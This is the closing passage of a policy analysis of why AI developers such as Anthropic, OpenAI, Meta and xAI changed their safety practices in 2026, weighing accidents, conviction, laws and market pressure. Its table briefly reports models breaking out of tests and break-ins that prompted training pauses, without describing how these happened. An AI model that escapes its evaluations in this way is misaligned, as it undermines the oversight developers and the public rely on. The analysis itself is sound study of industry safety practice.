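| Meta's access for METR, early 2026 | Rivals joining the same pilot | No | Practice | Unclear, perhaps rivals' example |
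| Pauses in training, summer 2026 | Models breaking out of tests | No | Practice, for some weeks | Accident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor test results | No | Practice | Product quality and the earlier accident |
| Anthropic's evaluators, October 2026 | Break-ins and a public resignation | No | Practice | Accident and conviction |
| OpenAI's evaluators, November 2026 | Its own accident, Anthropic's pledge and the accord | No | Practice, narrower than promised | Accident and copying |
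| Anthropic's delayed training, November 2026 | Signs that AI was speeding up AI research | No | Practice | Conviction |

Lagging developers have acted mostly because of laws and official deadlines, but much of what they produced was paperwork. The more demanding changes happened mostly at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers at the top of the index, and mostly after accidents. Accidents alone aren't enough, since xAI had two serious scandals and its score still fell. They seem to speed up changes that influential people at a company already wanted. Conviction best explains why Anthropic was the first to adopt both frameworks and embedded evaluators, though the company still weakened its promise to pause.

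None of these changes followed a known loss of customers, staff or capital, but developers may have acted to prevent one. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares in the summer of 2026, when another accident would have been especially expensive. Market pressure probably contributed to how fast OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise, and perhaps to Meta's decision to give METR access, but it contributed very little to anything xAI has done.

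*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. This deadline will make it easier to tell why a lagging developer changed. If xAI signs a contract in the last week of the year, for example, the deadline will be the obvious reason. What the auditors are allowed to see and publish will matter more than whether they are hired on time, since a developer can meet the deadline with an auditor who sees almost nothing.
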